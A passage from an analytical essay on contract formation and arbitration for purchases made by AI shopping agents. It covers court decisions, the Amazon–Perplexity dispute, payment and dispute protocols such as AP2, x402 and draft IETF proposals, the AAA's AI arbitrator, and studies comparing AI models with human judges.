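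Proskauer compares three decisions from 2026. In *Tejon v. Zeus Networks*, the Eleventh Circuit did not hold a subscriber to an arbitration clause because the link to the terms was in small grey text beneath two large red buttons. In *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage*, the Sixth Circuit enforced a clause on a mortgage site where the notice was directly below the buttons and the link was blue, although the judges called it a close question. In *Hoover v. Cleo AI*, a Pennsylvania court paused two users' claims for arbitration because they had pressed "I agree" on an updated screen, but it kept a third user's case in court because he had seen only an older screen with no explanation of which action would count as agreement.

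*How Powerful is One Click of a Mouse?* (Murphy, 2026) describes a California appeal in which a human agent did the clicking. An officer of Consumer Advocacy Group had bought seaweed snacks, phone mounts and other goods on Walmart's site. Each time, he pressed "Place Order", which the site said meant accepting terms that now run to nearly 13,000 words. When the group sued Walmart for failing to give chemical warnings, Walmart asked for arbitration. Nobody disputed that the officer had acted as the group's agent, and the court accepted that there "may" have been an arbitration agreement between the group and Walmart. But it refused arbitration because the group was suing on behalf of the state of California, which had not agreed to the terms. The case supports the idea that an agent's click can bind a principal, but the court did not have to decide the point.

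### Does notice mean anything to software?

Size and colour are clearly a poor test of notice to an AI agent that reads a page's code, because it reads small grey text as easily as a big red button. A court could therefore decide that notice to an AI agent is always good, but that isn't quite true of every agent. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser works from screenshots, so a cluttered page could in principle hide a link from it, as it could from a person.

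A court could also decide that notice to an agent is never sufficient, because the person the terms would bind never saw the page. Mondaq develops a moderate version of this argument. Courts rarely strike down standard online terms as unconscionable (grossly unfair), partly because the user had a chance to read them and went ahead. A user whose agent went through the checkout had no such chance, so they have a stronger claim than usual that the procedure was unfair. But the terms themselves are no worse when an agent accepts them, and most US courts require both unfair procedure and unfair terms.

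Older cases about automated software favour the seller. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a company's program queried a database every day and received the terms with each reply. The Second Circuit held the company to the terms because it knew what they were. In *Cairo v. Crossmedia* (2005), a California federal court enforced a clause on where to sue against a company that denied having read it. The company's programs had visited the site repeatedly, and the court treated those visits as enough to show knowledge of the terms. A shopper who sends an agent out once could argue that her case is different, because both companies ran collection programs at scale.

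A better test would be whether the seller put the terms where the agent could read them before committing, and whether the user had a realistic way to learn about them or forbid them in advance. A company that writes purchasing rules for its agent can both learn about the terms and forbid them. The test would also suit the sensor sale. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2001 that, under the UN sales convention, a seller must send its standard terms to the buyer or otherwise make them available, because the buyer has no duty to look for them. That reason is weaker for software, which can fetch a document in a second, but fetching the terms doesn't show them to the user.

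American judges have had few chances to choose among these views. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit observed that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents (quoted in McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

### Who decides whether there was an agreement?

Suppose the firm refuses to pay and the seller starts arbitration. The firm replies that its agent had no authority, so the firm never agreed to arbitrate. An arbitrator who rules on that objection seems to assume they already have the power that the firm disputes.

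Most countries solve part of the problem through separability, which treats the arbitration clause as an agreement separate from the contract around it. If the firm says the seller lied about the sensors, the arbitrator can declare the sale invalid and still keep the case, because the lie concerned the sensors and not the clause. The US Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Prima Paint* (1967) and confirmed it in *Buckeye Check Cashing v. Cardegna* (2006).

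Separability doesn't help the seller if the same defect affects both agreements. A program with no authority to contract at all could not accept the sale or the arbitration clause. In *Buckeye*, the Supreme Court expressly said its ruling did not address whether a signer had authority to bind the principal, and US courts usually decide that question themselves.

The sensor firm's objection is narrower. It authorised its agent to buy sensors, presumably on ordinary terms, and complains that the agent bought the wrong ones. The House of Lords considered this kind of argument in *Fiona Trust* (2007), a dispute over ship charters. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that an agent who exceeds his authority when agreeing the main contract's terms may still have had authority to agree to arbitration. On that view, the missing word could invalidate the sale but not the arbitration clause, and an arbitrator would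 decide who pays for the sensors.

Sellers often try to avoid a court hearing by adopting an institution's rules, which typically let the arbitrator decide whether the dispute belongs in arbitration. Walmart relied on such a rule, but, as Murphy reports, the California court said an arbitrator cannot decide this for a party that never agreed to arbitrate. French courts normally let the arbitrator rule first and review the decision later, while a German court will decide the question before the tribunal forms if either side asks.

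For a $19,000 order, one court hearing about the agent's authority could easily cost more than the sensors. Private arbitration based on clauses accepted by software will save little money if the losing party can always insist on that hearing first. Courts abroad may raise the issue again when asked to enforce the award, because the New York Convention requires an arbitration agreement in writing.

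### Consumers

In the European Union, most consumer arbitration clauses would not be binding even if the agent had clearer authority or the seller gave better notice. The 1993 directive on unfair contract terms lists terms that may be unfair, including those that require a consumer to take disputes exclusively to arbitration not covered by legal provisions. In *Mostaza Claro* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice held that a court asked to annul an award must consider whether the clause was unfair, even if the consumer had not raised this before the arbitrator. Germany also requires the consumer to sign the arbitration agreement personally, or with a qualified electronic signature, in a document that contains nothing else, so an AI agent can't meet the requirement by ticking a box.

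US law is much more favourable to arbitration. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, courts generally enforce arbitration clauses in consumer contracts, and since *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) they also enforce class-action bans in those clauses. Consumers can still argue that they never agreed to the clause or that it is unconscionable, and Mondaq's point about the absent user supports that challenge.

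A single worldwide system for consumer purchases therefore could not rely on a clause that the agent accepts at checkout. In Europe, it could offer arbitration after a dispute arises, when the consumer can make an informed choice, or a business could promise in advance to arbitrate whenever the consumer wants to.

In 2025 the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that drafts model laws, adopted a separate text for consumers, the *Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner describe it as much broader than UNCITRAL's Model Law, because it covers the contract that supplies a digital assistant to the consumer as well as the effects of using one. Like the Model Law, it is a template for legislators and has no legal force unless they enact it.

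### Settling the rules before the agents start

Businesses can address this by contract without waiting for legislation. The institute and UNCITRAL are preparing model terms that two companies could put in a framework agreement, or that an online marketplace could impose on its users. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner wrote the draft of May 2026, which the institute has not yet approved. If the companies add an arbitration clause to the framework, their human officers agree to it once, and it covers each order an agent later places. That removes most of the doubt about consent, but it doesn't help a buyer and a seller who have never dealt with each other.

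The draft makes each party responsible for what its system does, but offers a choice of exceptions for an "unexpected outcome". The parties can define that phrase as an action outside the limits set in the contract, an action that neither party could reasonably have expected, or a departure from the objectives the user gave the system.

The third definition would cover the missing word, since the firm's objective was waterproof sensors. It would release the firm entirely if combined with the simplest of the draft's exceptions. The seller would then bear the risk of an instruction that it never saw and could not check, and few sellers should accept that. The first definition is safer for the seller, but it helps the buyer only if the requirement was already in the framework.

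The draft has other exceptions that depend on notice. Under one, the firm is bound unless it promptly tells the seller that it does not want to be. A firm that compared the order with its instruction on arrival could do this, but one that waited until the sensors failed would probably be too late. Under another, the firm can object, but both parties must then agree that the action shouldn't count. A seller that had already shipped the goods would have little reason to agree, and the framework's arbitrator would have to decide the effect of a refusal.

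### When the merchant does not want agents

An arbitration agreement needs the merchant's consent as well as the buyer's, and some merchants do not want to deal with AI agents. Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet assistant, which shops inside customers' Amazon accounts. On 9 March 2026, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a federal judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken federal and California computer-crime laws by continuing after Amazon told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal.

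On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw the order out. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls the decision the first federal appeals ruling on how the computer-crime statute applies to AI agents. Rijo explains that Comet runs on the shopper's own computer, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back. The judges concluded that the shopper, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's site. McCarthy quotes them as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

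Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case went back to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

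The tool reasoning fits the attribution rules, because if the agent is the shopper's tool, its click counts as hers. But the judges limited their decision to computer access and said they were not creating a legal regime for AI agents. They also noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. FBT Gibbons had read the March order to mean that a merchant's ban overrides the user's permission. After the August decision, the ban no longer makes Perplexity's conduct a computer-access offence on these facts, but it may still put the shopper in breach of contract.

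Amazon is already using its terms this way. In September it began to block Meta's Muse, telling users in a pop-up that unauthorised agents violate the Conditions of Use that its customers have agreed to. According to Constantin, Amazon also says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that if websites rely more on such contracts, people could face serious legal exposure for not checking the terms of every service they visit.

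A merchant's ban on AI agents does not necessarily prevent a binding sale. If the merchant takes an agent's order, ships the goods and keeps the money, it will have trouble arguing later that no contract exists, even if it can suspend the customer's account for breaking the rules. A dispute clause in the account terms would normally still apply, because the customer accepted those terms personally when she opened the account. A guest checkout has no account terms, so the merchant would have to rely on a click by the software it had banned to prove that the customer consented to arbitration.

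## How would an arbitration over an agent's transaction run?

No human witnessed the sensor deal, so an arbitrator has to rely on what the software recorded at the time. Payment protocols now record the order and payment fairly well, but they record much less about the contract's terms and what the buyer wanted. Two software companies have drafted procedures for deciding disputes from such records.

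### What has to be on record

The arbitrator needs the order, the firm's mandate to its agent, the seller's terms on the day of the order, evidence that the buyer's agent accepted those terms, and a log of each program's actions that neither side can edit undetected.

Such a log usually relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula, H, computes from a file, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it:

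hash of entry *n* = H(content of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

If the provider later rewrites entry 12, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 13. The provider could still recompute every later hash and produce a new, consistent log, so somebody else, such as the seller or a timestamping service, should keep a copy of the latest hash.

This protects the log only after the software has written it. If the purchasing agent had dropped "waterproof" before making the first entry, an intact log would still show an apparently correct order for ordinary sensors.

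### What the payment protocols record

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google started, covers what the buyer has authorized the agent to do. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the money what it may pay. The merchant and those companies each return a signed receipt. If the buyer is present, she signs for the exact basket. Otherwise she signs limits in advance, and the agent later signs for a particular basket within them. The merchant must check the basket against those limits using ordinary code, not a language model.

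These records would help less with the missing word than with the price limit, because the shopping agent drafts the mandate from the user's request. AP2 requires a screen that runs without AI to show the user the draft before she signs. But if the agent had left out "waterproof", the firm would have signed for 500 sensors of any kind, and the seller could present that signature as evidence. Even if the mandate included the word, the merchant's software could test it only if somebody had defined a limit for it and a rule for checking that limit.

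The records are also split between the agent and merchant, who have the checkout records, and the payment companies, who have the payment records. A bank handling a chargeback would have to ask the merchant or the agent what was in the basket, since AP2 does not yet include a way to fetch that information automatically.

The x402 protocol is simpler. A program requests something from a website, the site replies with a price and a payment address, and the program pays, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar. Coinbase contributed the protocol, and in July the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that a new 40-member foundation would look after it. x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes an optional extension that makes the seller's server sign each offer and receipt. The offer contains the item's web address, the amount, the payment method and network, the payment address and an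 expiry time. The receipt contains the item's web address, the payer's wallet address, the network and the time.

Neither document includes the contract's terms or the principal's instruction, and an arbitrator can't tell from a wallet address which company to name in an award. x402 presents the receipt as proof of delivery, but the server signs one automatically whenever it answers a paid request successfully. A buyer who pays for today's weather data and gets yesterday's will have the same receipt as a buyer who gets the right data.

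### What the Legal Context Protocol adds

The Legal Context Protocol, which the AAA and Integra Ledger launched in June, addresses the missing terms. A seller puts a file at a fixed address on its website so that any agent can find it. According to Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, the file needs only one entry, a link to a downloadable copy of the seller's terms.

Everything else is optional. The seller can add a hash of the terms, which the parties then attach to the payment. The seller can also ask the buyer's software to sign that hash with a timestamp, as evidence of acceptance, and can name a method of dispute resolution, a jurisdiction and the exact text of the arbitration clause, with a separate hash of the clause.

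The hash is probably the most useful part. If the German seller changes its terms in March and the sensors fail in April, either side can compute the hash of the document it kept and compare it with the hash attached to the payment. Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* concedes that without a hash the evidence favours "whichever party kept better records, typically the larger one". Only the link is required, so this problem remains when a seller publishes no hash.

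The protocol isn't meant to solve the other problems in the sensor case. The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, the notes to a podcast with its president, lists model mistakes and agents' authority among the issues the protocol doesn't cover. An arbitrator would know which dispute clause the seller had published and whether the buyer's software signed it, but not who dropped the word "waterproof".

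Sellers can name any arbitration institution, but the AAA is well placed to get the work. A sample file in one Legal Context Protocol schema names the AAA's commercial rules and New York, although another sample uses a neutral placeholder. Integra's software for the protocol also includes AAA-backed dispute resolution.

### Have the payment protocols added dispute steps?

In March 2026, Legal Context Protocol's *The Problem* compared seven payment, commerce and identity protocols and found that none handled disputes. The comparison is useful but favours its publisher. It gives AP2 no credit for cryptographic proof of consent, although AP2's current version is built around signed mandates. It also credits the Legal Context Protocol with escrow and dispute resolution, although the protocol only provides optional fields that point to someone else's service.

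x402 has since added a specification for a payment method that reserves the buyer's money first and pays the seller later, with steps for cancelling and refunding. The proposal, *Add authCapture scheme specification* (A1igator, 2026), came from x402r, a project that promotes refundable payments, and x402's maintainers merged it on 13 May. The reserved money can be controlled by a person's account or by a program, including, in x402's words, "an arbiter contract with dispute logic". An arbitrator's decision to pay the seller or refund the buyer can therefore be carried out through this method, but x402 has no rules on who may complain, on what grounds, or with what evidence. x402's *Payment Schemes* describes three ordinary ways to pay, none of which includes a dispute step. AlgoVoi's *x402-refund-receipt* (2026), an independent draft, proposes a standard record of refunds but expressly leaves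 out the procedure for deciding them.

AP2 now has rules for checking its mandates and receipts once a dispute begins. The checks confirm that the signatures are valid and that the documents belong together. AP2 does not cover how the dispute should then be decided.

### From complaint to ruling

Stone (2026) tries to fill that gap with the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (*ADRP*). Stone works for SwarmSync.AI, which would choose the pool of arbitrators and so has an interest in the scheme. He submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards and accepts drafts from anyone. The IETF lists it as an individual draft with no formal standing, and it expires in March 2027.

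Before its agent starts work, each principal signs an arbitration mandate that names the pool of arbitrators, the governing law and the fees. When the agent buys something, an outside payment company holds the money in escrow. If nobody complains in time, the company pays the seller.

An agent that notices a problem can send its principal a flag, which is a short signed warning with no legal effect. Only the principal can file a dispute and pay the fee, although it may delegate this to a lawyer or compliance team. The principals' contract and the size of the transaction determine the dispute's tier, which sets the time allowed, the cost and the type of panel.

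| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to complain | None | 72 hours | 14 days |
| Filing fee | No filing possible | 10% of the price, from $1 to $100 | 10% of the price, from $50 to $1,000 |
| Who decides | Nobody | AI panel | Human panel |
| Time for the panel to rule | – | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to appeal | – | 12 hours | 48 hours |

Any transaction above $1,000 moves from tier 2 to tier 3. The arbitrators are drawn at random, so the parties cannot each choose one, though they often can in a large arbitration. Both sides submit evidence, and the panel releases the money to the seller, refunds it to the buyer, or splits it. The ruling goes into the log as a new signed entry that overrides the record of delivery without erasing it. Any outsider can run a short program to check the signatures and work out the payment, which the escrow company then makes.

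Either side can appeal to a panel of five different arbitrators for 1.5 times the original fee. Their decision is final. Later panels must cite earlier rulings on similar mandates or explain why they don't apply.

The draft sets no minimum time for the other side to answer. If an AI panel has four hours to rule, a small hotel could lose a case overnight, and a court might well decide that it had no fair chance to respond. The draft is also inconsistent about what happens when a panel misses its deadline. Its table of settings gives the buyer a refund, but its text recommends keeping the money in escrow and appointing a new panel. The second rule is better because the first benefits the buyer whenever the arbitrators are too busy to rule on time.

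The draft wouldn't cover the sensor sale, because its first version is limited to deals between businesses in the United States. For a domestic sale of the same size, the firm would pay the maximum fee of $1,000 and get a human panel. But it would have only 14 days to complain, and sensors in a harbour may take longer to fail. The panel also couldn't award more than the $19,000 in escrow, so the firm would have to go elsewhere to recover the cost of removing the sensors.

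### Should the agent be able to file?

By contrast, an earlier draft, *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), has the claimant's agent start the case by filing the claim. The other side's agent responds, and both submit evidence. A panel of people, AI systems or a mixture then issues an award as a PDF for humans and as structured data for software. A log of linked hashes records every step. The draft was also an individual submission without IETF endorsement, and it expired in April 2026. Kotecha's company, Consulate, runs a service based on it.

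Letting agents file claims is cheaper, particularly when a company has thousands of small ones and no time to read them. It is well suited to Kotecha's sample case, in which a customer claims $5,000 because a service took more than 200 milliseconds to respond, since that can be checked in the server logs.

But the responding agent can also admit parts of the claim, and if it doesn't answer in time, the service may rule against its principal by default. The agent that misread the sensor order could therefore also concede the case about it. Stone's rule is safer because someone with legal responsibility has to look at the complaint before it has any effect. A sensible compromise would let agents file routine claims below an amount the principal sets, but require a person to approve any admission.

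Kotecha's draft leaves more of the process open. The parties can choose arbitration, mediation or a technical expert's decision, and the draft has no appeal stage. It also needed more legal editing, since it refers to enforcement under a "Federal Dispute Act", which doesn't exist. Kotecha probably meant the Federal Arbitration Act.

### What code can decide

Stone's most useful idea is to separate disputes that code can settle from disputes about meaning. A program can check whether someone has altered the log, whether the agent's authority had expired, or whether the agent spent $25,000 when its limit was $20,000. Stone would send disputes about meaning to a panel, because a program can't normally settle questions such as whether sensors that match their description are fit for a harbour.

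The distinction matters because a signed log proves what an agent did, but buyers mostly complain that it did the wrong thing. The sensor order could have a valid signature, an unbroken log and a confirmed delivery, and still leave the firm with 500 useless sensors. Stone says earlier designs treated proof of the action as proof that the contract had been fulfilled. He is right that the two are different, though AP2, for example, offers its records only as evidence.

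Buyers can move some disputes into the first group by writing tests into the order. Under Stone's draft, a test might look for a phrase in the product description or run a small program on the delivered file. A harbour firm buying sensors could require the seller's specification to include a certain water-resistance rating. Software would then reject the order if the rating was missing, but it couldn't detect that a seller had listed the rating for sensors that leak.

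The draft only partly implements this split. Disputes in the first group are supposed to be resolved without an arbitrator, but the only algorithm Stone provides takes an arbitrator's signed ruling as an input. The algorithm checks that the ruling is genuine and converts it into a payment. It has no step that detects a broken log and orders a refund. Someone would have to write that step and decide who is at fault when the log is broken, since the party that kept the log may not be the party that gains.

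Writing the tests in advance also takes work that the buyer hoped to avoid by using an agent. Stone proposes a tool that turns ordinary English into tests. Every version of the system must include this tool, but the draft doesn't specify it. The tool could make the same mistake as the purchasing agent and drop "waterproof", in which case the sensors would pass.

### How many disputes would be left for a panel?

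Stone writes that about 40% of cases at Kleros, an online arbitration service, are about unclear specifications, and that systems such as eBay's and Upwork's settle at most 60% to 95% of disputes automatically. If that were right, code would handle most disputes and arbitrators would see only the rest.

These figures have no traceable source. The reference list includes the companies' names and some general documents, but no dataset or study. In the acknowledgements, Stone credits the figures to "Archaeologist", one of the agents on a panel in a brainstorming session on 25 April 2026. The names and the description suggest the panel consisted of AI agents. The percentages might be roughly right, but they aren't a sound basis for planning a service until someone finds the data behind them.

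Even a genuine figure would need careful interpretation, because under the draft a buyer who doesn't complain in time has approved the purchase. A platform that counts such cases as settled automatically will report a high rate whether its buyers were satisfied or just didn't notice the problem.

Stone is more cautious about his own system. He doesn't promise that it will settle 90% of disputes automatically, and he reports that another of the panel's agents gave only a 25% chance that typical orders would contain enough tests to settle even half of the disputes about meaning. He wants a 90-day trial run before launch, in which at least 60% of disputes settle automatically and no more than 2% are frivolous. Those conditions are reasonable, but he also requires that nobody has challenged the arbitration mandate in court. The lack of a challenge would prove very little, because a trial run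 without real money at stake gives nobody a reason to sue.

### The hotel in the wrong Portland

Stone works through one case. A small business asks its agent to book a hotel in Portland and doesn't name the state. The agent books a $250 room in Portland, Maine, but the business wanted Portland, Oregon. The agent flags the problem, and the business agrees and files a dispute, paying a 10% fee of $25. The order contains no tests, so the case goes to an AI panel.

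The panel finds that the instruction was ambiguous and the agent's choice reasonable, but that the business meant Oregon. It awards 70% of the price ($175) to the buyer and 30% ($75) to the hotel. Because the buyer didn't get a full refund, the panel treats it as having lost on a genuine issue and returns half of the fee ($12.50).

The business has therefore paid $275 and got $187.50 back, so it has lost $87.50 and still needs a room in Oregon. The hotel has $75 for a room it sold for $250. Under the draft, arbitrators also receive 2% of the price, here $5, from the losing side's money in escrow, but the example doesn't deduct this fee or specify which side counts as the loser after a split.

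The panel's decision to give the hotel 70% of the loss is strange. The hotel offered the room that the agent booked, as it had agreed to do, and nothing in the example suggests that it misled anyone or had reason to suspect a mistake. The vague instruction came from the buyer. A court applying ordinary contract law would probably hold the buyer to the booking, subject to the hotel's cancellation terms, and might reduce the amount owed if the hotel resold the room.

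The split has some merit, because a hotel that hears within three days that a guest isn't coming may be able to resell the room and lose little. But the panel in the example has no evidence about a resale, or even about the date of the stay. The ruling might also encourage sellers to reject vague orders. That would make sense if hotels could easily spot them, but a hotel in Maine can't reasonably ask every guest whether they meant Portland, Oregon. The buyer's agent could easily have shown "Portland, Maine" to its user before paying.

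Stone allows only the two principals as parties, which excludes the provider of the buyer's agent, whose software chose between two cities without asking. The escrow holds only the $250 price of the room, so the panel can only divide that sum between the guest and the hotel. The business would have to claim against the provider separately.

A real panel could decide this example differently. The hotel could appeal if it acted within 12 hours and paid $37.50. Without a successful appeal, the ruling would become a precedent, and later panels would have to follow it or explain why not. The simplest fix would be to tell panels to apply the contract and its governing law first. A seller that delivered what the order described would then keep the payment unless it knew or should have known about the mistake.

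The example also has a technical problem. It ends with AP2's software paying out the split, but Stone (2026) declines to treat AP2 as an escrow or settlement system in *VCAP-AP2*, a companion draft from the same month. Another payment service would have to hold the $250 and divide it.

### Claims worth less than the fee

Many payments by agents are much smaller than the price of a hotel room. The sample data request in x402's documentation costs a tenth of a cent.

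Suppose an agent pays 20 cents for a market report and receives an empty file. If the purchase is in Stone's first tier, the buyer can't complain. In the second tier, filing costs at least $1, five times the value of the claim. The winner gets the fee back, but a buyer who loses without offering new evidence forfeits all of it. If *p* is the buyer's chance of winning, the expected gain in dollars is:

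0.20*p* − 1.00(1 − *p*)

This is positive only if the buyer has more than an 83% chance of winning. If the loser would get half the fee back, the figure falls to 71%. Neither calculation includes the time of the person who has to approve the filing. The arbitrators' minimum pay of 50 cents is also more than the 20 cents in escrow.

Combining small claims would make them worth disputing, but each filing under the draft refers to a single payment. To prevent spam, Stone also suggests limiting each principal to disputes over 0.5% of its transactions in the past 30 days. If a buyer paid $1,000 for 5,000 empty reports in a month and bought nothing else, it could file 25 disputes and recover $5, while the seller would keep $995 for a service that failed every time.

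Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* also describes resolving disputes after a failure as uneconomic for large numbers of small transactions. It suggests checking delivery before the money moves, or settling accounts in batches. For the 20-cent report, a program could refuse to pay for an empty file, but it would probably pay for a full one that was nonsense. Seeking a remedy would then cost the buyer more than the remedy was worth.

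## Who should decide, a person or an AI system?

A human arbitrator is too expensive for the dispute over the 20-cent market report. At $300 an hour, one minute of her time costs $5, or 25 times what the buyer paid. A language model can read the file and draft a ruling for cents, so the smallest claims will realistically be decided by an AI or not at all. The parties to the $19,000 sensor dispute can afford a human arbitrator, so the question there is how much of her work a model can safely do.

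### The AAA's AI arbitrator

The AAA launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) called it the first AI tool that a major arbitral institution had deployed to generate awards. The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards.

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant files a short account of the claim online and pays $2,500. The respondent then has ten business days to respond. If it doesn't agree to the AI process, a case with an AAA clause goes to ordinary arbitration. If it does agree, the claimant submits its evidence and arguments, the respondent answers, and the claimant replies, each within ten business days.

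The model summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties correct the summaries. The model also picks the human arbitrator from the roster of the American Arbitration Association (AAA). According to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator*, the model then analyses the key issues, receives the arbitrator's comments on that analysis, and drafts an award. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite the draft before signing it. The parties never see the analysis or the draft, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator changed anything.

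The AAA tells the public that the tool "does not make case decisions on its own", but under the rules, parties who choose the process consent to the model making a "preliminary decision". Both can be true if the arbitrator really reconsiders the case. But much of the promised saving presumably comes from the arbitrator spending less time on each case, and an arbitrator with a fluent draft and five business days to issue the award may not look hard for reasons to disagree.

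There is little evidence yet on how this works in practice. By March 2026 the AI Arbitrator had produced no awards, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The AAA advertises cases that finish 20% to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Those figures can't come from decided cases, because the AAA was already quoting them in October 2025, when it attributed them to "early testing" (American Arbitration Association, *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*). If both sides use all their time, the steps above take 45 business days, or about nine weeks, not counting the stage where they correct the summaries.

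It isn't clear that the sensor dispute would qualify. The home page of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), *The World's Leading Provider of Dispute Solutions*, listed commercial cases as eligible in May 2026, but its *AI Arbitration Explained* still listed only construction cases in July. If the dispute did qualify, the fee would be 13% of the price of the sensors. The AAA expects to add consumer cases eventually. Many of these are already decided on documents alone, because Class Defense Blog's *American Arbitration Association announces new consumer and employment arbitration rules* (2025) explains that the AAA's 2025 consumer rules dispense with a hearing in cases of $25,000 or less unless the arbitrator wants one. A flat fee of $2,500 would make no sense for most consumer cases.

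### How models compare with human judges

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran have twice given an AI model a case that federal judges had already decided as part of an experiment. In *Judge AI* (2026), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 judges and 91 law students had received. Some versions of the file contained a precedent for upholding the conviction, and others contained a precedent for overturning it. The defendant either regretted the violence or mocked the tribunal, which should have made no legal difference. They gave GPT-4o each of the four versions 25 times.

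The defendant's attitude affected the judges but not the model or the students. When the precedent supported convicting the remorseful defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while 91% of the students and only 40% of the judges did. The 40% figure comes from very few people, because the 31 judges were spread over four versions.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) then tested GPT-5 on a more ordinary case, which 61 federal judges had decided. A woman had suffered $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and similar harm in a car accident. Nebraska law would compensate her in full, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and the judge had to choose which state's law to apply. In half the versions the judge sat in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies. In the others the judge sat in South Dakota, which has a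 looser standard that favors the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experiment's designers took that to mean the state where both parties lived.

GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so in 52% of their cases. The judges did worst, at 18%, when the looser standard led to the Kansas cap and the file portrayed the injured woman sympathetically. Applying the cap was legally correct in 46% of the judges' cases, but only 31% of the judges applied it. Posner and Saran suspect that many judges wanted the victim to receive full compensation. They also doubt that the South Dakota standard has one right answer, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate uses of discretion.

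Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while some older models did slightly worse than the judges. But 200 runs of one model aren't comparable to 200 judges, because they show how stable the model is on this file but don't show whether it would misread another.

Posner himself doesn't conclude that models should replace judges. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he argued that strict rule-following can be a weakness, since judges also use experience and a sense of justice. He said of close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". That is a good reason to keep people on courts whose published judgments shape the law. It matters less in a private arbitration over sensors, where the parties usually can't appeal and mostly want somebody to apply the contract. A model as literal as GPT-5 would probably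 have held the business to its hotel booking in Portland, Maine.

### Consistency and irrelevant facts

Other researchers have found models much less consistent. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 experiment by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win a series of legal disputes. Even with randomness set to zero, some models changed their answer to the identical question in up to half of the disputes. Those models are now old, but that may not fully explain the difference. The car accident case had a clear answer for anyone who followed the doctrine, whereas models are more likely to change their answers when the arguments are evenly balanced, as they often are in cases that reach an arbitrator.

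*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how consistently AI models judged the quality of other models' answers on general tasks. A model agreed with its own earlier verdict 86% of the time, and two different models agreed with each other 76% of the time. Earlier studies found that people agreed with each other 81% of the time in one setting and 66% in another, so the models were not unusually inconsistent. But they tended to prefer whichever answer came first, which could favor the claimant in an arbitration, since the claimant normally files first.

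An institution could cheaply test whether an AI system's decision varies at random or depends on which side's file it reads first. It could run each case 20 times, with the claimant's file first in half the runs, and send the case to a person if the winner changed. Nobody can do this with a human arbitrator, who remembers the first hearing. But a model that makes the same mistake in all 20 runs will look completely reliable, because the test detects only these two problems.

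Irrelevant facts may also sway an AI system's decision. Neither of Posner and Saran's models favoured the more sympathetic party, which is a strength. But Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* reports an experiment in which a remark such as "Red is the best color in the world" changed models' answers to a legal question about a tomato. This matters for commercial disputes, because their files can contain hundreds of stray remarks.

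### Unclear contracts

The sensor dispute may depend on whether "sensors for the harbour job" means waterproof sensors. Neither of Posner and Saran's experiments tested a question like this, but Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel studied such questions in 2024. According to Posner and Saran, Hoffman and Arbel asked several models about a royalty agreement for Duke Ellington's music that referred to a publisher's "other affiliates". The models read the phrase as including future affiliates, while New York's highest court had read it as covering only those that existed at signing.

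Progress on this task is hard to measure because it is hard to say who was right. Arbel and Hoffman see models as a cheap way to find out how ordinary readers would understand a phrase. Grimmelmann and colleagues replied, in *Generative Misinterpretation*, that small changes in the model or the question can reverse the results, and that nobody has shown that a model's output measures what the parties meant. The second objection would apply even to a much better model. The uncertainty may still be tolerable for a $19,000 sale, since a human arbitrator would also be guessing at what a reasonable buyer meant. But a human arbitrator could ask the parties how people in the harbour trade use the word.

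### When the arbitrator and the agent share a model

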